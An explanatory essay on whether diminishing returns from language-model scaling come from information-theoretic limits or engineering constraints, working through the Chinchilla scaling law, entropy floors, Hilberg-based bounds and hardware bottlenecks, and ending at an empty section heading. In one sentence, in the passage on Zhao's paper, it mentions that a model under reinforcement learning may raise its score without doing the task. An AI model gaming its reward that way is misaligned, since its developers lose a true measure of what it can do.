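# Are diminishing returns from AI scaling a limit of information theory or an engineering slowdown?

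## What diminishing returns are, and what would make them a limit

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. Developers cut a large body of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and largest part of training. Its scale is measured by the number of parameters, the number of tokens, and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Models improve fairly regularly as these grow, but each further gain requires more of them than the one before. This is usually what people mean by diminishing returns from AI scaling.

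People disagree about what causes diminishing returns. Some think the text sets the limit, because language is partly unpredictable and the supply of text is finite. Others blame chips, data handling and decisions about what to train, all of which money and skill can fix. Still others blame the method and think information theory, the mathematics of prediction and uncertainty, is the wrong test. The dispute is hard to follow without a measure of how well a model predicts, a formula for how that measure changes with scale, and a clear meaning for the word "limit".

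### Loss, entropy and the floor

The usual measure is loss, the average surprise per token on text the model has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The surprise is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7.

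Even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers put "tea" three times out of four and "coffee" the rest of the time. A model that gives exactly those odds has an average loss of 0.56, and no model can do better in the long run, because the phrase doesn't determine which word comes next. This minimum is the entropy of the source. A model that gives even odds has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives tea a nine in ten chance has a loss of 0.65. Both losses exceed 0.56 because the models' probabilities are wrong, too low for tea in the first case and too high in the second.

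The same split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Then

loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The sum −Σ p log p is the entropy of the source. It does not depend on the model's probabilities, q, so changing the model cannot change it. The sum Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Loss therefore equals the entropy of the source plus the model's divergence from it.

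In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied this identity to the curves they had measured for images, video and mathematics problems. As a model grows, its loss levels off toward a constant, which they called the irreducible loss and took as an estimate of the entropy. They took the loss above that constant, the reducible loss, as an estimate of the divergence. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with unlimited data could match the source exactly. If it could not, the constant would include some of the design's own error, and the true entropy would be lower.

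The floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach, depends on the body of text and the amount of context, so language has no single entropy. The entropy of the next token falls as more of the preceding text becomes available. Someone two hundred pages into a detective novel guesses the next word better than someone who has read one line of it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on this effect. Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate the floor for any given corpus by extrapolating from the losses of real models.

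Extrapolation sometimes gives a usable estimate of the floor. For photographs shrunk to eight pixels by eight, Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated floor. The floor was a practical limit there, because larger models had almost nothing left to learn from the images. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate. Six years later, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes loss as a shared measure for the industry, but still lists the unknown floor among that measure's weaknesses.

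### A scaling law worked through

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted to the final losses the formula

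L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they identify with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the amount by which even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of that ideal. B/D^β is the further cost of having trained on a finite sample in a finite number of steps. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponents α and β govern how fast the reducible loss shrinks.

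Chinchilla, the model they used to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens requires a hundred times the compute. The table extends the calculation by two such steps.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative | Reducible loss | Total loss |
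|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by 6 per cent. The same improvement looks large or small depending on which loss one looks at, and much of the disagreement over scaling comes from people looking at different ones.

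The constants are less precise than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and estimated a floor of 1.82, while Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated 1.69. A floor also applies only to the corpus it was estimated on. OpenAI reports losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, far below both figures, but it measures them on its own codebase rather than on general web text. The power law is an observed pattern, and there is no proof that it must continue. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them but was not certain, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced by Willison (2024).

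### Four things that people call diminishing returns

The table shows diminishing returns in one sense. Although the law holds exactly, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Using an earlier OpenAI scaling law, in which loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.05, he calculates that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. He observes that most of computer science would regard a method whose compute requirements grew this fast as one that does not scale. He sees the smoothness of the curves as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

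Ord's arithmetic is right, but it applies to total loss in a formula with no floor. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.94, but a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible part, which is the loss above the floor. Ord also notes that the later curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and he counts this as even worse scaling. A constant floor would produce such a bend by itself, even if the reducible part kept shrinking at the same rate.

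Results can also be worse than the power law predicts, which is a different complaint. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib, took the report as support for his long-held suspicion that a person who has absorbed ten good economics books will not learn ten times as much from a hundred more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that researchers had known and measured this all along, and had used the measured curves to plan their models. "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish," he wrote. The rumours were interesting because they hinted at a shortfall beyond the predicted one. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known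 power laws.

This seems the right standard for news, though a demanding one, because showing a shortfall requires the model's size, training tokens and loss, along with a scaling law fitted on comparable text. Gwern's comment also lists several possible explanations for a disappointing model. The training run may have broken down. It may have gone smoothly and still produced a model that predicted text less well than planned. The developer may have used only ten times the compute of the previous generation, when earlier large improvements took a hundred times, in which case the law predicts a modest gain. The model may predict text as well as it should without doing better on reasoning tests, or do better on the tests without impressing its users. Only a sound run with a worse loss than planned is a clear failure of the scaling law.

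Diminishing returns can also appear in ability, which is what tests measure and users care about. Lower loss is a means to that end, since people pay for programs that run and questions answered correctly. The policy-research centre CSET at Georgetown University described a case in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 per cent. The projected rate was about 80 per cent for a billion dollars and only 90 for a trillion. But record pass rates had already exceeded those figures when CSET wrote, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models. The projection may have fairly described the effect of size alone, but it had failed as a forecast of ability.

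Lower loss does not always mean greater ability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared the pretraining losses of well-known models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it according to a score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

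Last, diminishing returns per dollar depend on prices as well as on scaling curves. If chips become cheaper, gains per dollar can hold up while gains per FLOP shrink. The value of a better model matters too. Ord allows that financial returns may grow much faster than any technical measure of quality, in which case a poor scaling law could still be an excellent investment. Developers must also pay to run a model after training it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers go far past it to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the 2022 formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens takes as much compute to train as Chinchilla and reaches a loss of 1.96, compared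 with Chinchilla's 1.94. It is a slightly worse predictor, but since it is a tenth of the size, each token it produces takes roughly a tenth of the compute. On a chart of loss against training compute, that model would look like a small failure of scaling, even though its makers accepted the higher loss in exchange for lower running costs.

### What would make a slowdown a limit

A slowdown like these is not necessarily a limit. An information limit, in the strict sense, is a bound that follows from the statistics of the data and holds for learners of any design. An engineering slowdown has causes that money, hardware or better technique can remove. Difficulty alone is not enough to tell the two apart, as work on computer chips illustrates. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviewed the bounds on chips and separated tight limits from loose ones, which are true but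 too far from practice to constrain anyone. Engineers had found ways around several other limits, but Markov also pointed out that engineering difficulties may be the first sign of a limit nobody has identified.

Information could limit language models in three ways, and each corresponds to a part of the formula.

The floor is the plainest limit. If E is the entropy of the text, no learner can get its loss below E on that text with that context. If models are still far above the floor, it is a real but loose limit, as Markov's inequality can be. By the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part above E, was about 13 per cent of its total loss, and would be about 7 per cent after a hundredfold increase in compute.

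The exponent determines how fast models approach the floor. Models might be far from the floor and still approach it so slowly that they could not cover the remaining distance. If both exponents were twice as large, a tenfold increase in compute would halve the reducible loss from the same starting point. Under the fitted law, that takes a hundredfold increase. The exponent is an information limit only if the text fixes it for every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measurable statistics of the text, but their derivation relies on an assumption about fast learning that they expect to fail for some architectures. Hoffmann and colleagues urged designers of future models and training methods to raise the exponents.

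The supply of data can also be a limit, because a finite sample contains only so much information about its source, however long a model trains on it. If the training data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's predicted loss never falls below 1.85, well above the floor, no matter how many parameters the model has. More text lowers this limit, but the amounts needed are large. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, one estimation method in the 2022 paper gives 292 trillion tokens and another gives over 1,400 trillion. The formula's data term combines the effects of the finite sample and the finite number of training steps. The sample limits the available information, while the number of steps and how much each achieves depend on technique. A single fitted term can't separate these effects, and later arguments depend on this ambiguity.

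A removable cause can look very much like any of these, as it did in the years before 2022. Developers had followed earlier advice to spend most additional compute on parameters, and trained a series of very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. According to the formula, a model of infinite size trained on that much data would reach a loss of 1.94, the same loss Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters. Extending the trend from those very large models would have shown returns fading toward a limit. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the bad advice in part to earlier experiments that had used the same schedule for the size of the training adjustments in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. The apparent limit came from how developers had divided their compute, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, by dividing the same compute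 better.

Views about AI's diminishing returns therefore differ on four questions: how far models' loss is above its floor, whether the text or the method sets the exponent, whether useful data will run out, and how much a reduction in loss improves ability. Any argument that information theory limits what AI can do has to answer the last question, because ability may not flatten when loss does. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is a conjecture from a company with an interest in further scaling, but it has a small experimental precedent. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even among models whose loss on the images themselves had begun to level off toward its floor.

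## The case that the information in the data sets the limit

The view that information sets the limit starts from the fact that nobody can learn what the data does not contain. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) extends this to every task that involves producing text, arguing that reliability has a ceiling that depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. For example, someone who asks a model to suggest a present for a sister has left out most of what a good answer depends on. More context would resolve some of the uncertainty, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself, which a model of any size would be unable to remove.

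A ceiling does not explain why improvement slows on the way up. Explaining the slowdown requires deriving the exponent of a scaling law, which sets the rate of improvement, from the statistics of text without assuming a particular model design. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) is the fullest attempt to do this.

### From word counts to a scaling law

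Dębowski, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, connects four power laws that separate fields had mostly studied on their own.

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k^α, with α near 1. If α were exactly 1, the hundredth most common word would occur a tenth as often as the tenth. A few words therefore make up much of any text, while many others appear only once or twice. The theorems require α to be above 1 because otherwise the frequencies in an unlimited vocabulary would not have a finite sum.

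Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text of t words grows as t^β, with β below 1. At β = 0.8, a text ten times as long has only about six times as many distinct words, because common words appear early and new words from the tail of Zipf's distribution appear more and more rarely. In the simplest models, β equals 1/α, where α is the Zipf exponent, so a β of 0.8 corresponds to an α of 1.25. Real texts fit this relation less closely, and naive estimates give an α of about 1 alongside a β of about 0.8.

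Dębowski needs a guarantee that new words keep coming at some minimum rate. His first theorem turns Zipf's law into inequalities about how much probability lies in the tail. His third theorem derives the minimum rate from them, on two assumptions. The statistics of the text must not drift over time, and one appearance of a word must not raise the chance of another by too much. Language strains the second assumption, because words come in bursts: a surname on page 40 of a novel will probably be there on page 41. The theorem can allow for bursts, but at a price. If they are strong enough to halve a parameter that equals 1 for independent words, the guaranteed rate of new words falls like t^−0.4 instead of t^−0.2, and the final bound is correspondingly weaker. (The second theorem gives a maximum rate for words drawn independently, and the later steps do not depend on it.)

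Hilberg's hypothesis describes how the entropy of a text grows with its length. A hundred tosses of a fair coin have a hundred times the entropy of one toss, because earlier tosses don't help predict later ones. Earlier chapters of a novel do help predict later ones, so its entropy grows more slowly than its length. According to the hypothesis, the entropy of a text of t words is ht, where h is the long-run entropy per word, plus a surplus that grows like t^β. The surplus is what a reader has to learn along the way. It would level off for a source with a short memory, but if Hilberg was right, a reader of language always has more to learn. Hilberg estimated β at 0.5, on meagre evidence from very short texts. Researchers later used a compression program on corpora of up to billions of tokens and estimated β at about 0.8, with little difference between languages.

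Dębowski connects vocabulary to entropy with a toy language called the Santa Fe process. The language describes an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each fixed permanently by a coin toss. Every statement names a fact by its number and gives the answer, and the frequencies of the numbers follow Zipf's law. The answer to fact 5,012 is unpredictable the first time it comes up, but anyone who remembers it can predict it after that. Each new fact therefore adds one bit (0.69 nats) of surprise, and the surplus entropy grows as fast as the vocabulary.

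The fourth theorem extends this to any text that can be translated without loss into references and facts of this kind. It also assumes that the facts are independent of the order in which the text refers to them, and that each keeps some minimum of unpredictability even for someone who knows all the facts before it on the list. Dębowski calls this a highly idealised picture of language. The assumption of lasting unpredictability is the most doubtful. A person who knows some chemistry can work out the properties of many compounds they have never read about, and to the extent that a learner can infer unseen facts from seen ones, the surplus is smaller than the theorem implies.

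The fifth theorem delivers the scaling law. It holds for any process, including ones whose statistics drift, so long as the text still has a Hilberg-type surplus after the learner has read t tokens. With a term for compute left out, it gives

loss − h ≥ A · max( t^−(1−β), C · n^−(1−β)/β )

where t is the number of training tokens, n is proportional to the amount of information the model can hold, and A and C are constants.

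The toy language shows where the exponents come from. Suppose β is 0.8 and a learner has read a million independently chosen statements. It has met about 85,000 different facts, nearly all of them common, and the chance that the next statement concerns a new fact is about 7 per cent. After a billion statements, that chance is about 1.7 per cent. Reading a thousand times as much text therefore cuts the surprise from new facts by a factor of four, which is what an exponent of 0.2 means. Limited memory has a similar effect. If a model has room for only n facts, it does best to keep the n most common. The combined frequency of the remaining facts falls as n^−0.25, however much the model reads.

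This argument does not depend on transformers, chips or training methods. It treats the learner only as a set of probabilities with limited information content, and an unreported coin toss is equally hard for every learner to guess. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on loss and, through it, a maximum speed of improvement, but it does not guarantee that any learner will reach that speed.

The treatment of compute is weaker, as Dębowski acknowledges. He represents the compute spent on training by how unpredictable the finished model is to someone who has seen the training data, so a training program that made no random choices would count as using no compute, however long it ran. The theorem also concerns the average loss on the hardest later stretch of text, while developers usually report the average loss over a test set.

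The theorem also fits the measured exponents poorly. A Hilberg exponent of 0.8 caps the data exponent at 0.2 and the parameter exponent at 0.25. These caps apply to loss above the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that includes a floor and got exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, both above the caps. Dębowski compares the caps with the values that Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Those values are well under the caps, which would suggest that models of that generation were learning far more slowly than the text allowed, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from a formula without a floor.

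Real models can't beat a true bound, so something in the comparison must be wrong. The Hilberg exponent may be lower than 0.8. It would have to be about 0.72 or less to permit the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, and a compression program could well overestimate it, because the program's slowness in learning adds to the surplus it measures. The fitted exponents may also be off, or the number of parameters may be a poor guide to how much information a model holds, as Dębowski suggests. He says the theorem does not predict exact exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues do try to predict one, using an added assumption about how quickly correlations between tokens fade.

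### Why code improves more reliably

Dębowski's bound is about predicting text in general. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, asks why scaling works much more reliably for some tasks than for others. Zhao argues that the ceiling on progress depends on the task's "information structure," which in practice means the feedback that reaches the learner, and sorts tasks into five levels.

| Level | Feedback | Examples | Predicted result of scaling |
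|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: rival hypotheses produce identical observations | The halting problem | No progress possible |
| 1 | Adversarial: the target moves in response to the learner | A ranking algorithm that its users try to game | Unstable |
| 2 | Noisy: each observation is unreliable, but enough of them settle the matter | Spam detection, image classification | Depends on the amount of data |
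| 3 | Indirect: errors come to light eventually, but nothing confirms success | Program testing, learning a formal language from examples | Converges, without confirmation |
| 4 | Direct: a procedure can check every output at once | Compilation, type checking, formal proof | Predictable |

Code does well in this scheme for three reasons. Its syntax is strict, so every valid program in the training data carries exact information about the rules. Its errors are local, since a type error points to a particular line. And programs are built from parts that keep their meaning when moved, so what a model learns from one codebase is useful in another. Learning to write code from examples is a Level 3 problem, because the examples include no labelled mistakes, but developers can add Level 4 tools, such as compilers that filter the training data and test suites that score the model's attempts.

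Reinforcement learning fares worse in Zhao's account. A reward that arrives after a long series of actions does not show which action earned it. The model's behaviour changes as it learns, so old data goes out of date, and the model may find ways to raise its score without doing the task. Reinforcement learning has still greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. Zhao argues that those models had first learned a great deal from ordinary pretraining and then practised on problems with reliable checkers, which would mean that reinforcement learning works where feedback is already good.

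Another objection is that models improved at coding because there is so much code to train on. Zhao replies that natural language is even more plentiful, yet models have improved less reliably at structured reasoning in it. Zhao also argues that programs that learn board games can generate unlimited practice but still run into the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning. The second argument is weak because board games are among the great successes of reinforcement learning, as Zhao says elsewhere in the paper.

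Some of the supporting results are theorems. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, for instance, no efficient program can learn a standard encryption function from examples of its inputs and outputs, even though the function is easy to compute with the key. The link between the levels and the behaviour of real models is a conjecture, because no theorem in the paper ties a level to a scaling exponent. Zhao predicts that, given similar architectures and amounts of data, tasks at higher levels should scale more predictably than tasks at lower levels, and says that a systematic violation of that ordering would be evidence against the framework.

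This is a real test only if researchers assign the levels before they see the results. Zhao offers four checks for assigning them, including whether the data shifts in response to the learner and whether every output can be verified at once. By those checks, formal theorem proving is at Level 4 and should improve reliably with scale. Zhao cites recent results as consistent with that, but later in the paper lists proving theorems among the things such systems cannot do.

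The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, is harder to fit into this scheme. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer correctly for every program, and Zhao puts the problem at Level 0. But Zhao reports that automated tools found the answer for all 2,057 programs in a 2025 competition, and that language models were about as accurate on the same programs. People write programs with ordinary loops and familiar patterns, and it is often possible to learn to predict whether such programs stop. A task's level therefore depends on which instances come up in practice, and we can't infer it from a theorem about all possible instances.

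Zhao's paper also departs partly from the strict view that information sets the limit, because it proposes remedies that would each move a task up the hierarchy. These include splitting tasks into smaller ones with clearer feedback, exposing intermediate steps, and building a checker that is independent of the model. If developers can raise a ceiling by building a better checker, a slowdown beneath that ceiling is at least partly an engineering problem.

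### Papers that speak of a wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue from the size of the scaling exponents, which measure how fast error falls as resources grow. Both work on computer simulation, where Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling. These methods have an exponent of 1/2, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times the work, which simulation specialists already regard as slow. For language models, Coveney and Succi round the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues up to 0.1, which favors the models. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^10 times the resources. With the unrounded exponent for compute, 0.05, it takes 10^20 times.

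The arithmetic is correct, but it is the only part of the argument that follows strictly from the premises, which are fitted exponents and the treatment of loss as if it were an error. Coveney and Succi warn that comparing loss to error is "not entirely correct", since zero loss may not be desirable. They define a wall as the point where more resources make models worse, and say that models are "wall-free, for now" because the exponents are still positive. Their complaint is that progress now takes too many resources to sustain, and they consider the debate about a wall comparatively marginal.

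Coveney and Succi also offer a hypothesis about why the exponents are small. A neural network's layers turn bell-shaped distributions of inputs into outputs with other shapes, which is part of what lets it learn. In complex systems, such distributions often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Sampling fat tails accurately takes much more data, 10,000 times as many samples in one of the paper's examples. Errors might therefore persist and accumulate until they cause what Coveney and Succi call an information catastrophe. The change of shape follows from ordinary calculus, but they concede in an appendix that the fat tails do not, and they do not calculate a scaling exponent from them.

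Critics replied that the small exponents came from ignoring the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, accept that a floor matters. They start with an exponent of about 1/3 for the loss above the floor, add a constant floor, and calculate the slope of the total loss. As models grow, the slope falls from 1/3 into the range of 0.05 to 0.1 and keeps falling. They still conclude that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant at the scale of modern models.

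The calculation supports the critics of Succi and colleagues better than it supports Succi and colleagues, because a constant floor flattens the slope of total loss by itself. This happened in the curve that Ord took for worse scaling. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss takes a hundredfold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of 0.15, but the same improvement gives an exponent of only 0.014 when measured on total loss. A perfect learner that had reached the floor would have an exponent of zero. In a simulation, an error that never vanishes is a sign of a faulty method. Succi and colleagues apply the same standard to language, where the part of the loss that never vanishes may simply be the entropy of the text.

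Succi and colleagues have a better argument, based on a formula from Sharma and Kaplan that sets the exponent at about 4/d. Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it. When small flat tiles approximate a smooth surface, halving their width cuts the squared error by a factor of 16 in any dimension, but it takes four times as many tiles in two dimensions and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Succi and colleagues take d to be about 100 for language, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and they expect a lower one for rough, irregular data. If this held for every learner, it would be an information limit in the strict sense. But they describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the error could fall faster. Their conclusion that any data set with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1 requires 4/d to be an upper bound or the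 exact value. The tiling argument also describes only one way of approximating a smooth function, so a method that exploited other structure in the data could do better.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) rely much more on theorems in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They argue that hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, is inevitable at any scale. Their first proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalisation technique. It lists all the models and all the possible questions, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The second theorem strengthens this to infinitely many errors for each model. Its printed proof contains a slip, because the rule for choosing which model to contradict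 picks each model only once. A rule that kept returning to every model would repair it.

The proof shows that for any list of models there is some set of true answers on which they all fail. It constructs those answers to contradict the models. The answers to questions people ask about medicine or tax law do not depend on what a model will say, and the theorem does not show that models must get any of them wrong.

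The third theorem concerns the halting problem and is closer to a real task. If a model that always answers yes or no made only finitely many mistakes about which programs halt, adding a table of corrections would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Any such model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues infer that the same impossibility applies to practical questions, such as whether a loop will terminate, but the competition results that Zhao cites give reason to doubt this. A model could also avoid false answers by saying that it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues object that this reveals incompleteness, which is true, but leaving a question unanswered isn't hallucination.

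They also present two results about information. The first is a counting argument that a model of limited size cannot reproduce most functions exactly, because there are far more possible functions than short programs. The second concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. According to their fourth theorem, the number of examples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to m/ε², with a further logarithmic factor, where m is the number of facts and ε the permitted error. The dependence on ε looks wrong for facts that the training data states correctly. A learner that has seen each fact once can remember it and make no errors, and about 18 million random examples have a 99 per cent chance of covering a million equally likely facts. The proof treats a standard estimate of how many examples are enough as the minimum required.

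The part about m is sound, and it matches Dębowski's toy language: nobody can work out an arbitrary fact they haven't encountered. Real models do struggle with such facts. Mohsin and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a factual precision below 40 per cent on people whose Wikipedia pages drew fewer than ten views a day, compared with over 90 per cent for the most popular subjects. They accept that letting a model look things up reduces such errors, but maintain that it cannot remove them for every possible question. That is a reasonable claim about guarantees, but none of these theorems gives the rate at which errors should fall as models grow, or the size at which they should stop falling.

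### What the bounds would have to show

These bounds, such as the unsolvability of the halting problem, applied just as much when language models were improving fastest. A permanent bound can slow progress at a particular time only if models were once far from it and have since come close, so anyone who attributes the slowdown to these bounds has to show how close current models are to them.

Dębowski's inequality suggests a way to check whether models are near the bound. Researchers would estimate the Hilberg exponent and the constant A for the text that a model learned from, then compare the minimum loss at that model's size and amount of data with the loss it achieved. They would need the constant as well as the exponent, because a learner whose excess loss was always ten times the minimum would improve with the same exponent as the bound, even though better methods could remove nine tenths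 of that excess. Nobody has a reliable value for the constant, and the usual estimate of the exponent conflicts with the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, so the comparison can't yet show that models are near the bound.

If models were close to a bound that holds for every learner, systems with quite different designs trained on the same text should reach nearly the same loss, and changes in technique that used to lower it should stop working. The equivalent indirect evidence for Zhao's hierarchy would be a task on which successive models level off at the same score, then improve again when developers add a better checker without enlarging the model.

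## The case that the slowdown is a matter of engineering

Chinchilla showed that better technique could remove an apparent limit. People who blame engineering for the slowdown reported in late 2024 point to other removable causes. The machines that run models had too little memory for the largest ones, and some training runs went badly. Companies also got more for their money from reinforcement learning than from larger pretraining runs. The time that chips spend waiting for data has not yet contributed to the slowdown, but it will probably slow the very large runs of the next few years.

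### Memory in the machines that serve models

To run a model, chips need its parameters in fast memory. At one byte each, eight trillion parameters take up eight terabytes, and the chips need at least as much again to keep track of the conversations they are serving. No single chip has nearly that much memory, so operators split a large model across several chips, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Nvidia's standard servers linked eight chips this way. Splitting a model across a few servers slows it only a little, but a much larger model has to send data constantly over the slower network between servers, which makes each token slower and more expensive to produce.

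Nvidia's racks of 72 linked chips, along with newer systems from Google and Amazon, eased this constraint. According to one outside estimate, models with several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, and at first only for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while OpenAI had to wait until 2026 for enough of the 72-chip racks. The estimate is inferred from what the hardware can hold, because these developers do not publish their models' sizes.

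GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the usual example. Outside estimates give it about eight trillion parameters, of which it uses about one trillion for each token. If those estimates are right, OpenAI probably designed it for the 72-chip racks but had to serve it on eight-chip servers, which was slow and expensive. Too little memory also holds back reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out many attempts at each task. A model that is expensive to serve is therefore expensive to train this way, and the largest models missed much of the reinforcement learning that was improving smaller ones.

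The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on model size raises the loss. Suppose limited memory had held developers to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, so all additional compute went to training on more text. A hundredfold increase in compute would have cut the reducible loss from 0.247 to 0.128, only trivially above the 0.124 they would have reached by enlarging the model too. After another hundredfold increase, the loss would be 0.096 with the cap and 0.062 without it, so the cap would remove nearly half of the second gain. But the capped model would need 140 trillion tokens for the first step and 14 quadrillion for the second, so developers would soon run out of text. The calculation also suggests that the memory constraint at first did more harm by keeping prices high and limiting reinforcement learning than by worsening prediction.

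### Chips that wait for data

Developers have increased training compute mainly by using more chips at once. The first transformer, in 2017, took 8 chips and 12 hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 chips and about two months. Adding chips becomes less efficient as each chip's share of the work shrinks. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations and about 3d² memory reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. When the pieces are small enough, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

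Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, since testing it directly would take millions of chips. They found that with the hardware and methods of the time, a three-month training run would start to use its chips much less efficiently above about 10^28 FLOP and would be impossible above about 10^31 FLOP.

The upper limit comes from latency, the minimum delay when one chip sends a signal to another. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives an example. At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens and the system adjusts the parameters, and the next step cannot begin until the adjustment is complete. A model with 400 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 4 million tokens, needs 2 billion steps and about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If it has 120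 layers, the chips must exchange results about 480 times per step, which takes 4.3 milliseconds at 9 microseconds per exchange. Over 2 billion steps, the exchanges alone would take about 100 days, and adding chips would not shorten this time.

Better hardware could raise these limits, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to raise them by no more than a factor of a hundred. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. Nvidia's H100 calculates faster than its predecessor, the A100, but the largest training run it can do efficiently is smaller because its memory and network links did not speed up as much as its arithmetic.

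Larger batches are more promising because they reduce the number of steps. Adding tokens to a batch brings little benefit above a critical size, but this size seems to rise as reducible loss falls. Better models should therefore be able to use larger batches. Epoch AI calculated that if the critical size grows as fast as it did in one set of experiments from 2024, efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute in its main estimate.

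When chips wait for data, a company needs more of them or more time for the same training compute, which lowers the return on each dollar. The wait does not change the loss that a given amount of compute achieves. It also cannot explain the disappointments of 2024 and 2025, because the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the level at which efficiency should begin to fall.

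### Runs that went wrong

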